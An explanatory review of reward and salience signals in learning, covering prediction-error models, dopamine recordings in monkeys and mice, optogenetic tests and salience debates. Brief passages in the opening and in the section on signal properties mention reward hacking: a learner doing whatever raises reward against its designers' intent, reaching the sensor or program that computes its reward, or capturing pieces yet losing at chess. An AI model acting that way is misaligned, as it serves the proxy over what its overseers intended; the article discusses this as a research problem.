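# Salience signals and reward signals in learning systems

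## What reward and salience signals do in a learner

Reinforcement learning is the study of how animals and machines learn from the consequences of their actions. Most of its theory is based on reward, a positive or negative number that scores an outcome and that the learner adjusts its behaviour to increase. An event is salient when it strongly attracts attention or drives learning, whether it is good, bad or neutral. An unexpected meal and an unexpected electric shock are both salient, though only the meal is rewarding.

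Reward and salience signals are easy to confuse because a rewarding event usually also attracts attention, and the same burst of brain activity (or number in a program) can fit either description. The difference affects what a learner comes to pursue. A machine that learns from reward tends to do whatever raises the reward, including things its designers never wanted. This is a central problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. A signal that only marked events as worth learning from might avoid this problem, or might reproduce it in a different form.

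### Reward, policy, value and model

A textbook chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, gives the standard formal model. An agent (the learner and decision-maker) interacts with an environment (everything outside the agent). At each step, the agent observes the environment's state and takes an action. One step later, it receives a reward and enters a new state. States and actions can be as complex as the task requires, but the reward is always a single number. In the chapter's example, a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office receives +1 for each can and −3 each time its battery runs out and it has to be rescued.

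The agent's policy is the rule by which it selects actions. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* represents it as a function that gives the probability of each possible action in each state. Learning adjusts those probabilities to raise the total reward over time. To do that, the learner needs values as well as the latest reward. A value is the learner's estimate of the reward still to come from a situation or an action. When the robot's battery is low, driving to the charger earns nothing and searching might earn a can, but driving to the charger can have the higher value because it removes the risk of losing 3.

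Valence is whether an outcome is good or bad for the learner. It depends on both the outcome and the learner's condition. For example, Diederen and Fletcher point out in *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* (2020) that hunger raises the value of even a small or bland meal.

The last component is the predictive model, which represents what will happen rather than what the learner prefers. Schultz (2013), in *Updating dopamine reward signals*, counts knowledge of situations, rules, sequences and conditional probabilities as models in this sense. A standard test shows why theorists distinguish models from values. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone precedes a certain food, and the food then loses its appeal somewhere else, with no tone playing. Nasser, Calu and colleagues (2017), in *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, note that animals respond differently the next time they hear the tone,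 even though it has never been paired with the devalued food. A model that links the tone to the food can produce this change, but a stored value for the tone cannot, because nothing has happened to update it. Researchers call learning model-based if it uses a predictive model and model-free if it relies only on stored values.

### Learning from prediction errors

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed the best-known rule for how an expectation changes. In its simplest form it reads:

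V ← V + α(R − V)

V is the current expectation, R is the outcome, and the arrow means "becomes". The difference R − V is the prediction error. Each experience changes the expectation by a fraction of that error, so learning stops when the error reaches zero. The fraction is the learning rate α (alpha), which is between 0 and 1. In an example from Diederen and Fletcher, someone expects £10 and receives £16, so the error is £6. With a learning rate of 0.5, the next expectation is £13.

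The sign of the prediction error can differ from the valence of the outcome. A person who expects £10 and gets £5 has a negative error even though the outcome is good. Someone who expects a shock worth −1 and gets nothing has an error of +1, which fits the argument, also in Diederen and Fletcher, that relief can act as a reward.

Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026), in *PALMS*, their simulator of conditioning experiments, set out the fuller rule for several cues at once:

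ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

ΔV is the change in one cue's strength, λ (lambda) is the maximum strength the outcome can support, and ΣV is the sum of the predictions of every cue present. This sum explains a classic finding called blocking. If a light already predicts juice perfectly, and a tone then joins the light before the same juice, the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, and the animal learns almost nothing about the tone. Pairing a cue with a reward is therefore not enough for learning; the reward must also be at least partly unexpected. The constants α and β are the "salience" of the cue and of the outcome, which here means their physical intensity. A louder tone therefore produces faster learning, but the learning rate for a given tone and outcome stays constant.

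The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats each trial as a single moment. Temporal-difference learning extends it to events that unfold in time, with this error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V(now) is the value of the state the learner is leaving, and V(next) is the value of the state it enters. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. The reward prediction error δ (delta) is the reward received plus the newly expected reward, minus what the learner expected before. The learner then adds αδ to V(now).

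Suppose a tone comes at unpredictable times, and a drop of juice worth +1 follows shortly after it. At first the tone has no value, so the juice produces an error of δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Over repeated trials, the tone's value climbs towards 1 and the error at the juice shrinks to zero. The tone now produces an error instead. The tone brings no juice itself, but it moves the learner from a state worth about 0 to a state worth 1, so with γ = 0.9 the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. If the juice doesn't come, the error when it was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Recordings of dopamine cells in monkeys later showed a similar pattern.

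So far the error has trained only values. In what researchers call an actor-critic system it trains the policy too. Cesarano (2026), in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, writes out the usual equations. The critic is the part that holds the values and computes δ. The actor holds a preference H for each action in each state, and higher preferences make actions more probable. After each step the actor applies

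H ← H + α·δ·e

where α is the actor's own learning rate and e, the eligibility trace, is large for actions the learner has just taken and fades for older ones. A lever press that leads to a positive δ becomes more likely, and one that leads to a negative δ becomes less likely. The direction of the change in behaviour comes entirely from the sign of δ.

### When the size of the error sets the speed of learning

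A fixed learning rate is awkward in a changing world. A learner that has good predictions should not overturn them for one odd result, yet it should revise them quickly once the world has changed. In 1980 Pearce and Hall proposed that animals learn faster about a cue when its recent consequences have surprised them. *Dissociable Learning Processes Underlie Human Pain Conditioning* uses a common modern form of the rule:

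α(next) = η|δ| + (1 − η)α(now)

The vertical bars denote the error's absolute value, which is its size without its sign. The constant η (eta), between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the latest surprise gets relative to the old learning rate. This averaging improves on Pearce and Hall's first version. Fixman and colleagues explain that in that version, a cue with no outcome could lose all its capacity for learning in a single trial.

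This rule sets only the speed of learning, so modellers often combine it with the Rescorla-Wagner update, which sets the direction. Suppose two learners each start with an expectation of zero, a learning rate of 0.2 and η = 0.5. One gets juice worth +1 after every cue, and the other gets a shock worth −1.

| Trial | Value after juice | Value after shock | Next learning rate, both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
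| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.68 | −0.68 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0.30 |

On the first trial the errors are +1 and −1, so the values move in opposite directions, but the learning rate rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 for both learners. A reader therefore can't tell from the last column alone which learner got the juice. Both then learn quickly, and their learning rates fall again as the outcomes become predictable. With the rate fixed at 0.2, four drops of juice would have raised the value only to 0.59.

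An unsigned signal can still change the value a learner arrives at. If a shock comes first and juice second, the second error is 1 − (−0.2) = 1.2, and the faster rate moves the value from −0.2 to +0.52. The fixed rate would have moved it only to +0.04. The surprising shock raised the learning rate, so the juice changed the value more. The learning rate doesn't favor either outcome, but it sets how much weight the next one gets.

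The rule also applies to each cue separately. If a tone has been misleading and a light has been reliable, learning should speed up only for the tone. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) applies this idea to linear transformers, AI models that keep a running memory of their input, by keeping a separate history of errors for each feature. In a controlled comparison, a simpler rule that responded to overall surprise updated both cues at the same rate.

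Nasser and colleagues review experiments on rats that support the idea. In one, a light always came before a tone, and food followed on half the trials. For some of the rats, the experimenters then left out the tone whenever no food was coming. Those rats later learned faster about the light when it preceded a new outcome, as Pearce and Hall's theory predicts when an expectation is broken. However, the missing tone coincided with missing food, so the surprise was not wholly neutral. In another experiment, the amount and timing of a reward changed without warning, and a group of cells in the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, fired more both when the reward improved and when it worsened. When the researchers silenced that region, the rats adapted less to the changes. The cells' firing comes close to a physical |δ|, although the experiment involved only rewards.

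The evidence in people comes mostly from fitting equations to their choices and estimates. *Signed and unsigned reward prediction errors dynamically enhance learning and memory* reports that a model fitted participants' learning better when unsigned errors adjusted its learning rate and the rate also decayed over time. The largest reported improvement was over a plain Rescorla-Wagner model with neither feature, so that comparison alone cannot show that the unsigned errors were responsible. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* describes the link between errors and learning rates as mostly understudied.

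Nicholas Mackintosh argued in 1975 that animals attend most to the cues that best predict outcomes, which is nearly the opposite of Pearce and Hall's view. Both views have experimental support. Nasser and colleagues find that results tend to favour Mackintosh's view when many cues compete and Pearce and Hall's when there are only one or a few. This pattern makes sense if Mackintosh's process selects what to learn about and Pearce and Hall's monitors for changes. A model by Le Pelley, which Fixman and colleagues include in their simulator, multiplies the two kinds of attention.

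### The meanings of salience

"Salience" has several meanings in this literature, and arguments about it often depend on which one a writer means. Physical salience is the intensity of a stimulus, such as the loudness of a bang or the brightness of a flash. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* points out that it does not depend on any link with reward or punishment. The Rescorla-Wagner constants represent this kind of salience.

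Schultz groups novelty and surprise together, but *Novelty or Surprise?* describes confusing them as a problem in dopamine research and elsewhere. A stimulus is novel if the learner has not encountered it before, whereas an event is surprising if it contradicts an expectation. A familiar event can therefore be surprising, such as a school bell ringing at the wrong hour.

An improbable event is not always surprising. Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016), in *Balancing New Against Old Information*, give the example of parking at a shopping mall beside a green BMW with a 5 in its number plate. That exact car was very unlikely to be there, but nobody is surprised, because nobody expected a different one. Shannon surprise, the oldest mathematical definition, is the negative logarithm of an event's probability, so its value for the BMW is very high. Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation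 changes the learner's beliefs. Faraji and colleagues propose a measure that also accounts for how committed the learner is to those beliefs. Suppose two colleagues each gave a candidate for chief executive a one-in-four chance, but one was fairly sure that someone else would win and the other had no opinion. If the candidate gets the job, the measure is higher for the first colleague, who is indeed more surprised. The Pearce-Hall rule uses a much cruder measure, the absolute difference between the predicted and actual outcomes.

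Events that matter to a learner's welfare have motivational salience. It drives the learner to approach food and avoid predators, but it reflects only how important something is and does not indicate which response is right.

Incentive salience differs from the other four kinds of salience, despite its name. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, describe it as a magnet-like quality that makes a reward, or a cue for it, wanted. It pulls the learner towards the reward or cue and affects motivation at the moment of action, whereas a learning rate determines how much to revise an estimate. Zhang and colleagues separate this "wanting" from "liking", the pleasure of the reward itself. For example, a person with an addiction may feel a strong pull towards a drug that gives little pleasure.

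They also separate this pull from learned value, unlike earlier modellers, who had equated the two. In their account, the brain computes the pull afresh at each encounter from the learned value and a factor κ (kappa) for the body's current state. κ is 1 when that state has not changed since learning. Hunger raises it above 1, and a full stomach lowers it below 1. In one version of the model, κ multiplies the learned value. But a positive multiplier cannot make a repellent cue attractive, as salt appetite seems to do. An animal that has learned to dislike a cue for intensely salty water can want it once its body lacks salt, before it has tasted the salt in that state. For such cases, a second version adds the logarithm of κ to the learned value. In their simulation, the aversive cue's learned value approaches −1.3, so adding 2 would give a pull of about +0.7 without new learning.

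### Three questions to ask of a signal

A signal's name is a poor guide to what it does. It is more useful to ask whether the signal is signed, whether it trains the predictive model, the value estimate or the policy, and whether the learner's own actions can change it.

A signal has the kind of sign that matters for reward only if one direction means better and the other means worse. *Biomechanics do not predict perceptual and cognitive consequences of force augmentation* (2026) coded a "heavy" outcome as 1 and a "light" one as 0, and fitted both the Rescorla-Wagner rule and its Pearce-Hall hybrid. The resulting errors can be positive or negative, but neither is better for the participant. The pain-conditioning study coded pain as 1, so a positive error there means more pain than expected.

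What a signal trains matters at least as much. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* contrasts two kinds of error with examples from a coffee shop. Getting a free doughnut with the morning coffee produces a positive reward prediction error. Finding the shop closed produces a state prediction error, a mismatch between the situation the learner expected and the one it found, which updates its predictive model. But the closed shop is also a disappointment, so the example mixes the two errors. Diederen and Fletcher give a cleaner example, in which a person expects an apple and gets a pear they like equally well. This produces only a state prediction error, because the fruit is unexpected but the reward is as good as expected.

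The same quantity can have different effects depending on how a system uses it. *Worth Remembering* (2026) uses surprise to decide when a robot should store detailed visual information as a memory, while other systems use a similar error as a reward for exploring. If |δ| replaces δ in the actor's equation, an action that brought a shock gains as much preference as an action that brought juice. The policy then learns to increase surprise.

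The third question has a standard answer in the case of reward. An agent's actions influence which rewards it gets, but *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places the computation of reward outside the agent, even when it physically happens inside the robot or animal. The agent may know exactly how its reward is computed, but by definition it cannot change that computation arbitrarily. This is a condition for a well-posed problem, and a real machine might still be able to reach the sensor or program that produces the reward. The reward may also measure the wrong thing. In the chapter's example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and still lose the game.

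Surprise is harder to place outside the learner because it depends on the learner's own predictions. It fades as those predictions improve, and the learner's behaviour can also change it. Diederen and Fletcher describe theories in which the best behaviour minimises surprise, which an agent can do by improving its model or by choosing actions with predictable results. If surprise sets only the learning rate, training doesn't directly push the policy to seek or avoid it. If the policy's update uses surprise as a score, actions that move the score in the favoured direction become more likely, whether or not the learner has found out anything useful.

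## Monkeys, juice and the reward prediction error account of dopamine

Dopamine is a chemical that certain neurons release onto others, changing how they respond and how strongly they connect. Diederen and Fletcher put the number of dopamine neurons in the human brain at only about 400,000. Most are in two small regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Their fibres reach many parts of the brain, including the striatum, a deep structure that helps to select actions. According to the reward prediction error account, brief bursts and pauses in the firing of these neurons carry the δ of temporal-difference learning, with bursts signalling outcomes that are better than expected and pauses signalling outcomes that are worse.

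The account grew out of more than a decade of recordings and a parallel line of theory, as *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* describes. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) joined the two.

### The recordings

The researchers recorded the impulses of single dopamine neurons while an alert monkey did a simple task. When a small light came on, the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. Several days later, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light came on. The neurons now fired at the light, and the juice produced no burst.

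The third result came from trials in which the monkey made a mistake and got no juice. The neurons fired at the light as usual, but their firing rate dropped well below normal when the juice should have come. This dip came more than a second after the light, and no outside event marked the moment, so it must have depended on an expectation of when the juice was due.

The dip in firing when expected juice doesn't arrive is also the best evidence that the signal has a sign, positive when the outcome is better than expected and negative when it is worse. If the neurons had responded only to juice, they would have kept firing for it once the monkey expected it. If they had responded to any surprise, they should have fired a burst at the omission, because missing juice is as surprising as juice the monkey didn't expect.

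Timing also mattered. Once the neurons had stopped responding to predicted juice, a drop that came half a second early or late set off a burst again. Firing also dipped at the usual time when the juice was late, but not when it was early. In the simplest version of the theory, the prediction runs on a clock started by the light, so firing should dip at the usual time even after early juice. Because it didn't, the early drop must somehow have cancelled the prediction.

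Each of these responses appeared in 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons. Independent teams later replicated the pattern in rodents, according to The Transmitter. Dips are harder to measure than bursts because the neurons fire only three to five times a second at rest. A burst can triple that rate, but a dip can only lower it to zero. Schultz argues that the neurons can still signal the size of a negative error, because larger errors produce longer pauses in firing.

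### Three results from one equation

The temporal-difference error reproduces all three results, much as it did for the tone and the juice. Adding a wait between the cue and the reward shows how the error travels from one to the other. Suppose a trial consists of a light, a wait and a drop of juice worth +1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the discount factor be 1 and the learning rate 0.5. The light comes at random times, so the value of the moment before it stays at 0. Each trial then has three errors:

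- at the light: V(light) − 0
- at the start of the wait: V(wait) − V(light)
- at the juice: 1 − V(wait)

| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the wait | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| After long training | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After long training, no juice | 1 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial the juice is completely unexpected, and the error of 1 raises V(wait) to 0.5. On the second trial, entering the wait therefore produces an error of 0.5, and the error at the juice falls to 0.5. The error at the start of the wait raises V(light), and the process repeats on later trials. In every rewarded trial the three errors add up to 1, because each value is added in one error and subtracted in the next. So learning moves the error back to the earliest event that predicts the juice without changing the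 total, and the error stops at the light because nothing predicts the light.

Schultz and colleagues simulated a longer trial, with cues at steps 10 and 20 and the reward at step 60, and the error moved to the first cue in the same way. Their model treated each moment after a cue as a separate state with its own adjustable weight. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain tracks time in this way.

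A further prediction, in the middle column of the table, is that the burst should slide backwards through the wait during learning instead of just fading at the juice and growing at the light. Earlier studies did not detect this slide, but researchers at Harvard University later did. They suggested that others had missed it because well-trained animals tend to treat any new odour as a possible sign of reward, which complicates the dopamine response.

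In another experiment that Schultz reviews, reward became more likely the longer an animal had gone without it. The dopamine burst at reward was smaller after a longer wait. A learner that relied only on stored values would have shown larger bursts, because it would expect less each time no reward came. The expectation used to compute the prediction error can therefore draw on a predictive model of the task, although in 2013 Schultz knew of no evidence that the error helps to build that model.

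In the 1997 account, the dopamine signal corrects predictions, like the critic's error, and makes an animal more likely to repeat actions that coincide with a rise in dopamine, like the actor's update. Schultz and colleagues also pointed out that a single number sent to many brain regions carries no information about which reward arrived, so an animal that relied on it alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty.

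### Causal tests

*The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* points out that recordings alone cannot show that dopamine causes learning. Optogenetics can test this directly. Researchers insert a gene for a light-sensitive protein into the dopamine neurons, then switch the neurons on or off with flashes from an implanted optical fibre.

Steinberg and colleagues (2013) combined this method with blocking. Their rats first learned that one cue predicted sugar water. The researchers then presented a second cue with the first before the same sugar water, so blocking should have kept the rats from learning much about the second cue. But the rats did learn about it when the researchers activated dopamine neurons as the sugar water arrived, because the artificial burst replaced the missing prediction error.

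*Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* lists this "unblocking" among the effects of stimulation, along with preventing extinction, the fading of a learned response after its reward stops. Stimulation prevents extinction because the burst offsets the negative error that would have lowered the cue's value. Silencing dopamine neurons has the opposite effect, and animals come to avoid the place where it happens. In a monkey experiment from the same review, juice followed each of two pictures, and dopamine stimulation also followed one of them. Over 20 to 25 repetitions, the monkey came to prefer that picture, and its dopamine neurons responded more strongly to it.

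The evidence in people is less direct. Diederen and Fletcher describe a study that compared L-DOPA, which the body converts into dopamine, with haloperidol, which blocks dopamine's action. Participants on L-DOPA had larger prediction-error signals in the striatum and won more money in a learning task than those on haloperidol. But these drugs act for hours and throughout the brain, so the study can't isolate the effect of brief dopamine bursts.

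Unblocking might also have occurred because the stimulation made the sugar water seem better. If the sugar water's worth rose from 1 to 1.5, the error would be 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. If the pulse itself acted as an error of 0.5, the total would be 0 + 0.5, and the rat would learn just as much about the second cue. An experiment published in 2025 was designed to separate these explanations. Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes conclude in their commentary on it, *Dopamine and learning* (2025), that dopamine drives learning by generating a prediction error and not simply by changing the perceived value of the reward.

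The timing of stimulation also supports the prediction error account. In *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value*, mice made visual choices for water. Their dopamine firing followed the predicted value before the outcome and the prediction error after it. Brief light pulses affected learning when they altered this firing at the outcome, but not when they altered it as the picture appeared.

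None of this makes dopamine the reward. A fully expected drop of juice is still a reward, and the monkey still works for it, yet it produces no burst. An artificial pulse is a special case, because it adds to the error no matter what the animal expected:

δ = pulse + r + γV(next) − V(now)

The pulse enters this sum in the same place as the reward r, so a learner that can trigger pulses will learn to trigger them. Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*, showed that mice would work for a pulse that imitated the roughly 200-millisecond response to a natural reward. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* reports that mice pressed a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons, and that some kept pressing even when each press also shocked their feet. An animal normally influences its prediction errors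 only through what it does and what it expects, but the lever gave these mice direct control of the teaching signal.

Researchers still dispute whether animals will work for a dopamine burst of natural strength. In later experiments, stimulation at the frequencies seen in ordinary learning worked as a teaching signal but did not support robust self-stimulation. An animal's willingness to work for stimulation may therefore depend partly on how far it exceeds what the brain produces naturally.

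Researchers also disagree about what the error trains. In the standard account it changes stored values, so a cue that comes before a burst should become valuable in itself. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* tested this in three experiments on rats, with and without reward. The cues did not acquire value, but the rats learned which event followed each cue, even when that event was worthless to them. On this evidence, a dopamine burst can train the predictive model. A burst can also shape choices. Pan Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues found that mice kept adjusting their choices to earn dopamine stimulation paired with a sound, and a model that learns the value of each action described their behaviour best.

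### A circuit that computes the error

In these experiments, researchers supplied the error from outside, but the brain has to compute it itself, and for a long time nobody knew how. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, a preprint posted in October 2025, Campbell, Ra and colleagues traced much of the computation to a loop between dopamine neurons and the striatum.

They first removed natural reward from the task. Five mice smelled one odour that was followed by light stimulation on 75% of trials and another that was followed by nothing. The light activated dopamine fibres in the lateral nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, and the researchers set its strength to match the dopamine response to a drop of water. Over days of training, the dopamine response developed all the features Schultz had seen with juice. Dopamine rose at the odour, dipped when the expected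 stimulation failed to come, and responded less to stimulation that the odour had predicted. Three control mice, whose dopamine fibres did not respond to the light, showed none of these features.

The new responses were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. Campbell and colleagues suggest that their stimulation was too limited, because it affected one small area on one side of the brain, or that it lacked something that accompanies a natural reward.

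The next step was to find where the brain stored the prediction. Most neurons in the striatum belong to two types, D1 and D2, named after the dopamine receptors they carry. Training strengthened the response of D1 neurons, but not D2 neurons, to the odour that predicted stimulation. The D1 neurons did not respond to the dopamine itself. Their activity therefore behaved like V in the equation, a learned prediction separate from the outcome.

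The researchers then stimulated D1 neurons in mice that had learned nothing about the odours, using seven patterns that included steady trains of pulses and rising and falling ramps. If D1 activity represents value, the equation predicts the dopamine response to each pattern. For a steady train that raises V from 0 to 1, with γ = 0.9 and no reward, the error is 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 when the train starts, 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 while it continues, and 0 − 1 = −1 when it stops.

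Dopamine followed this pattern, with a burst at the start of the train, a level slightly below normal during it and a dip at the end. The middle phase is the most informative. While the input stayed constant, a circuit that detected only changes would return to its normal level, but the temporal-difference error should stay slightly negative, and more negative for stronger input. The recordings matched the temporal-difference error.

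The initial burst was surprising because D1 neurons inhibit the cells they connect to. They most likely inhibit other inhibitory cells, which frees the dopamine neurons to fire. Delayed inhibition follows the burst. In effect, the circuit adds the current value and subtracts the value from a moment ago. A mathematical filter with one positive and one negative phase explained 81% of the variation in dopamine release in data not used to fit it.

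The balance between the two phases would also set the discount factor. Campbell and colleagues estimated it at 0.53 per second, so a reward one second away counts for about half as much as an immediate one. One earlier study found 0.56, but another found about 0.9. It is still a hypothesis that this balance explains why some individuals are more impatient than others.

In a final experiment with real water, the researchers used a drug to temporarily silence the lateral nucleus accumbens in trained mice. The dopamine response to the predictive odour shrank and the response to the predicted water became much larger, while the response to unexpected water stayed the same. The equation predicts this combination if the drug removes part of the expectation, V, because the odour then signals less reward and the predicted water is more surprising.

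Mesa (2026) reports in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* that outside researchers welcomed the work but named several limits. Kauê Costa of the University of Alabama at Birmingham noted that the team measured facial movements after odour training, and said evidence that the mice's choices changed would strengthen the claim to have found the minimum circuit. The mice were also awake, so other brain regions could have contributed. Nathaniel Daw of Princeton said it is still unclear how the brain sets the value of a reward, the r that the stimulation bypassed. Vijay Namboodiri of the University of California, San Francisco, said the results do not totally rule out his rival model, in which dopamine helps animals learn what causes what. Naoshige Uchida, who led the study, does not claim that all reward learning depends on reward prediction error, or even on dopamine.

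### Dopamine that climbs towards a reward

Dopamine in the striatum often climbs steadily as an animal runs towards a reward at a known place, which seems to contradict the reward prediction error account. Under that account, dopamine should stay flat in a well-trained animal because no prediction errors remain along the way. With a discount factor of γ = 0.8 and a reward worth 1, the last three positions on the track have learned values of 0.51, 0.64 and 0.80. Each step brings the animal to a higher value, but discounting cancels the gain exactly, as in 0.8 × 0.80 − 0.64 = 0. Yet the ramps in dopamine persist long after animals have mastered the task.

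Experiments in virtual reality suggest that dopamine follows changes in value rather than value itself, although the simplest explanation is that it represents value, which does rise as the reward gets closer. When researchers suddenly moved mice forward along a corridor, dopamine jumped briefly, and it jumped more after a longer move. It also climbed more steeply when the corridor went by faster.

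A dual-process model proposed in 2026 explains the ramps as real prediction errors. It assumes that the brain has two estimates of value. One is a stored value that changes slowly through temporal-difference learning. The other is a value that the brain infers quickly from a model of the task, for example from the distance to the goal. The error is then

δ = r + γ[kV(inferred, next) + (1 − k)V(stored, next)] − V(stored, now)

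where k sets how much weight the inferred value gets. The inferred value affects only the target, the part of the equation that learning moves the stored value towards. The part after the minus sign contains only the stored value, because that is the estimate in need of correction.

Early in training the stored values are close to 0, but the animal may already know where the reward is. With k = 0.5 and γ = 0.8, steps onto the three positions produce errors of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.51 = 0.20, then 0.26, then 0.32, so the error grows as the animal approaches the goal. Once the stored values match the inferred ones, every error returns to 0. Until then, the animal can still run well because the inferred values can guide it.

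This fits several findings that earlier theories did not explain well. Ramps appear within a few visits to a new rewarded place and fade slowly over long training. They return when researchers change which place has the larger reward. A reward at one goal also makes the next ramp towards it steeper, even if the animal takes a different route. Slow learning about each position could not produce this effect. Ordinary odour experiments don't usually produce ramps, perhaps because nothing in them marks how close the reward is.

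So far, support for the model comes from simulations of existing experiments. The simulations fix k at 0.5 and do not explain how the brain infers the second value. The model predicts that the inferred values reach dopamine neurons from the frontal cortex. This can be tested by silencing that pathway, which should abolish the ramps.

### Movement and variety among dopamine neurons

The evidence is strong that many dopamine signals behave as signed errors, but it doesn't cover all of them. Some dopamine neurons respond to shocks or to novelty, and Schultz attributes part of this to an early response that occurs before the stimulus has been identified. Dopamine signals may also differ between brain regions. *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons* found similar activity in three regions of the striatum while mice made decisions, and temporal-difference errors could account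 for it. But Campbell and colleagues did not test the tail of the striatum, where dopamine may help animals learn about threats.

A more basic objection is that the bursts may control movement. In *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) recorded and manipulated dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area while measuring the subtle forces that mice exert even with their heads held still. They argue that dopamine regulates how an animal performs an action and need not have a role in learning. Movement can't easily explain the drug experiment by Campbell and colleagues, though. Silencing the accumbens increased mouth movements after both expected and unexpected water, but it increased the dopamine response only to expected water.

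The same dopamine burst could both produce learning and drive behaviour directly. In the usual version of the theory, dopamine updates the value of a cue, and that value then drives the animal's response. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that the burst also drives the response directly. If this is right, some of the behaviour that follows stimulation is an immediate effect of the dopamine, much like incentive salience, and experimenters who treat all of it as learning will overestimate how much the animal learned from the dopamine.

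## Dopamine responses to shocks, novelty and neutral cues

If dopamine carries a reward prediction error, a cue for something unpleasant should make dopamine neurons fire less. Many do, but in 2009 Matsumoto and Hikosaka reported two types of dopamine neuron in monkeys. One type fired more at a cue for reward and less at a cue for a puff of air in the face. The other type fired more at both cues. Bursts from this second type didn't distinguish good from bad, so they could signal motivational salience.

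Other experiments have found dopamine responses to shocks, unfamiliar lights, odd sounds and cues that predict nothing of value. Some researchers conclude that dopamine carries a general signal of importance or surprise. Others suspect that the experiments made animals confuse these events with rewards, or that the responses are reward prediction errors in a less obvious form.

### The first tenth of a second

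When experimenters alternate cues for punishment with cues for reward, 35 to 65% of dopamine neurons respond to the punishment cue with a burst, but fewer than 15% respond that way to an unexpected air puff. Schultz's main objection to the salience account is that a salience signal should produce the opposite pattern, because the puff is more intense and more important than a small picture that warns of it, and just as surprising.

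His explanation divides the dopamine response into two parts. The first begins within 100 milliseconds of the cue, lasts 50 to 150 milliseconds and is the same for rewarding, neutral and unpleasant cues. He argues that the brain has detected something at that point but hasn't yet identified it. The second part depends on the cue's value. An experiment separated the two parts by showing monkeys moving dots whose direction determined the chance of reward but took a moment to see. The neurons' first burst was the same for every direction, and their firing began to reflect value 150 to 200 milliseconds later.

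Suppose the first part of the response adds 0.3 for any cue, while the second adds 0.7 for a reward cue and −0.7 for a punishment cue. The total is then positive for reward (1.0) and negative for punishment (−0.4). A researcher who looked only for early bursts would still conclude that both cues excite the neuron.

Control experiments support this explanation. In one, researchers kept the picture that signalled punishment but used a sound instead of a picture to signal reward. The punishment cue then excited less than 15% of neurons, down from 65%. It was as salient as before, but it no longer resembled a cue for reward. In another experiment, lowering the overall chance of reward from 75% to 25% cut the share of neurons that responded to unrewarded cues from 63% to 1%.

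With such controls, Schultz estimates that 10 to 15% of dopamine neurons respond to both reward and punishment, compared with 70 to 80% that carry reward prediction errors. Even the neurons excited by air puffs fire less when an expected reward doesn't come. A missing reward matters to the animal too, so these neurons should fire more if they signal only salience.

This accounts for much of the 2009 result, but salience could still play a part. A tenth of the neurons could matter a great deal if their fibres all went to one region, and a count across the midbrain can't rule that out. The early burst also doesn't distinguish reward from punishment. Schultz treats an early burst at a punishment cue as a false response, but it does release dopamine in rats. The burst shrinks as the timing of the stimulus becomes easier to predict, so it partly reflects surprise about timing. Schultz suggests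 that it gives an animal a head start towards a possible reward, and that the animal loses little if it has to stop 200 milliseconds later because there isn't one.

The dopamine burst depends on perception as well as on the stimulus. When monkeys had to report whether a barely detectable stimulus was present, their dopamine neurons responded to it only if the monkeys noticed it.

### Unpleasant and unexpected sounds

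Dopamine release in rats shows similar early and late parts when they hear an unpleasant noise. In *Dopamine in the Nucleus Accumbens Signals Salience of Auditory Deviance*, Iizuka, Yamaki and colleagues (2026) confirmed that rats avoid white noise, then played it to 37 rats for six seconds at a time. They measured the release with fibre photometry, in which an implanted optical fibre picks up light from a protein that glows when dopamine binds to it.

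Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose slightly about 0.1 seconds after the noise began and fell well below its starting level by 0.6 seconds. It stayed low during the noise and rebounded about half a second after it stopped. In standard deviations of the signal, the rise was 0.22, the fall 0.86 and the rebound 0.74. The researchers interpret the rise as an alert, the fall as the noise's negative value and the rebound as relief. A slow measurement would blend these three changes. Schultz similarly suggests that relief may explain some of the dopamine increase that older studies, which sampled over many seconds, found in response to unpleasant events.

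The main experiment tested responses to surprise in 21 rats. The rats heard a short sound every 0.8 seconds, with the same pitch 90% of the time and a different pitch the other 10%. The less common sound was both rare and a break in the pattern. To separate these two effects, the rats also heard a control sequence of ten equally common pitches, in which the same sound was just as rare but broke no pattern.

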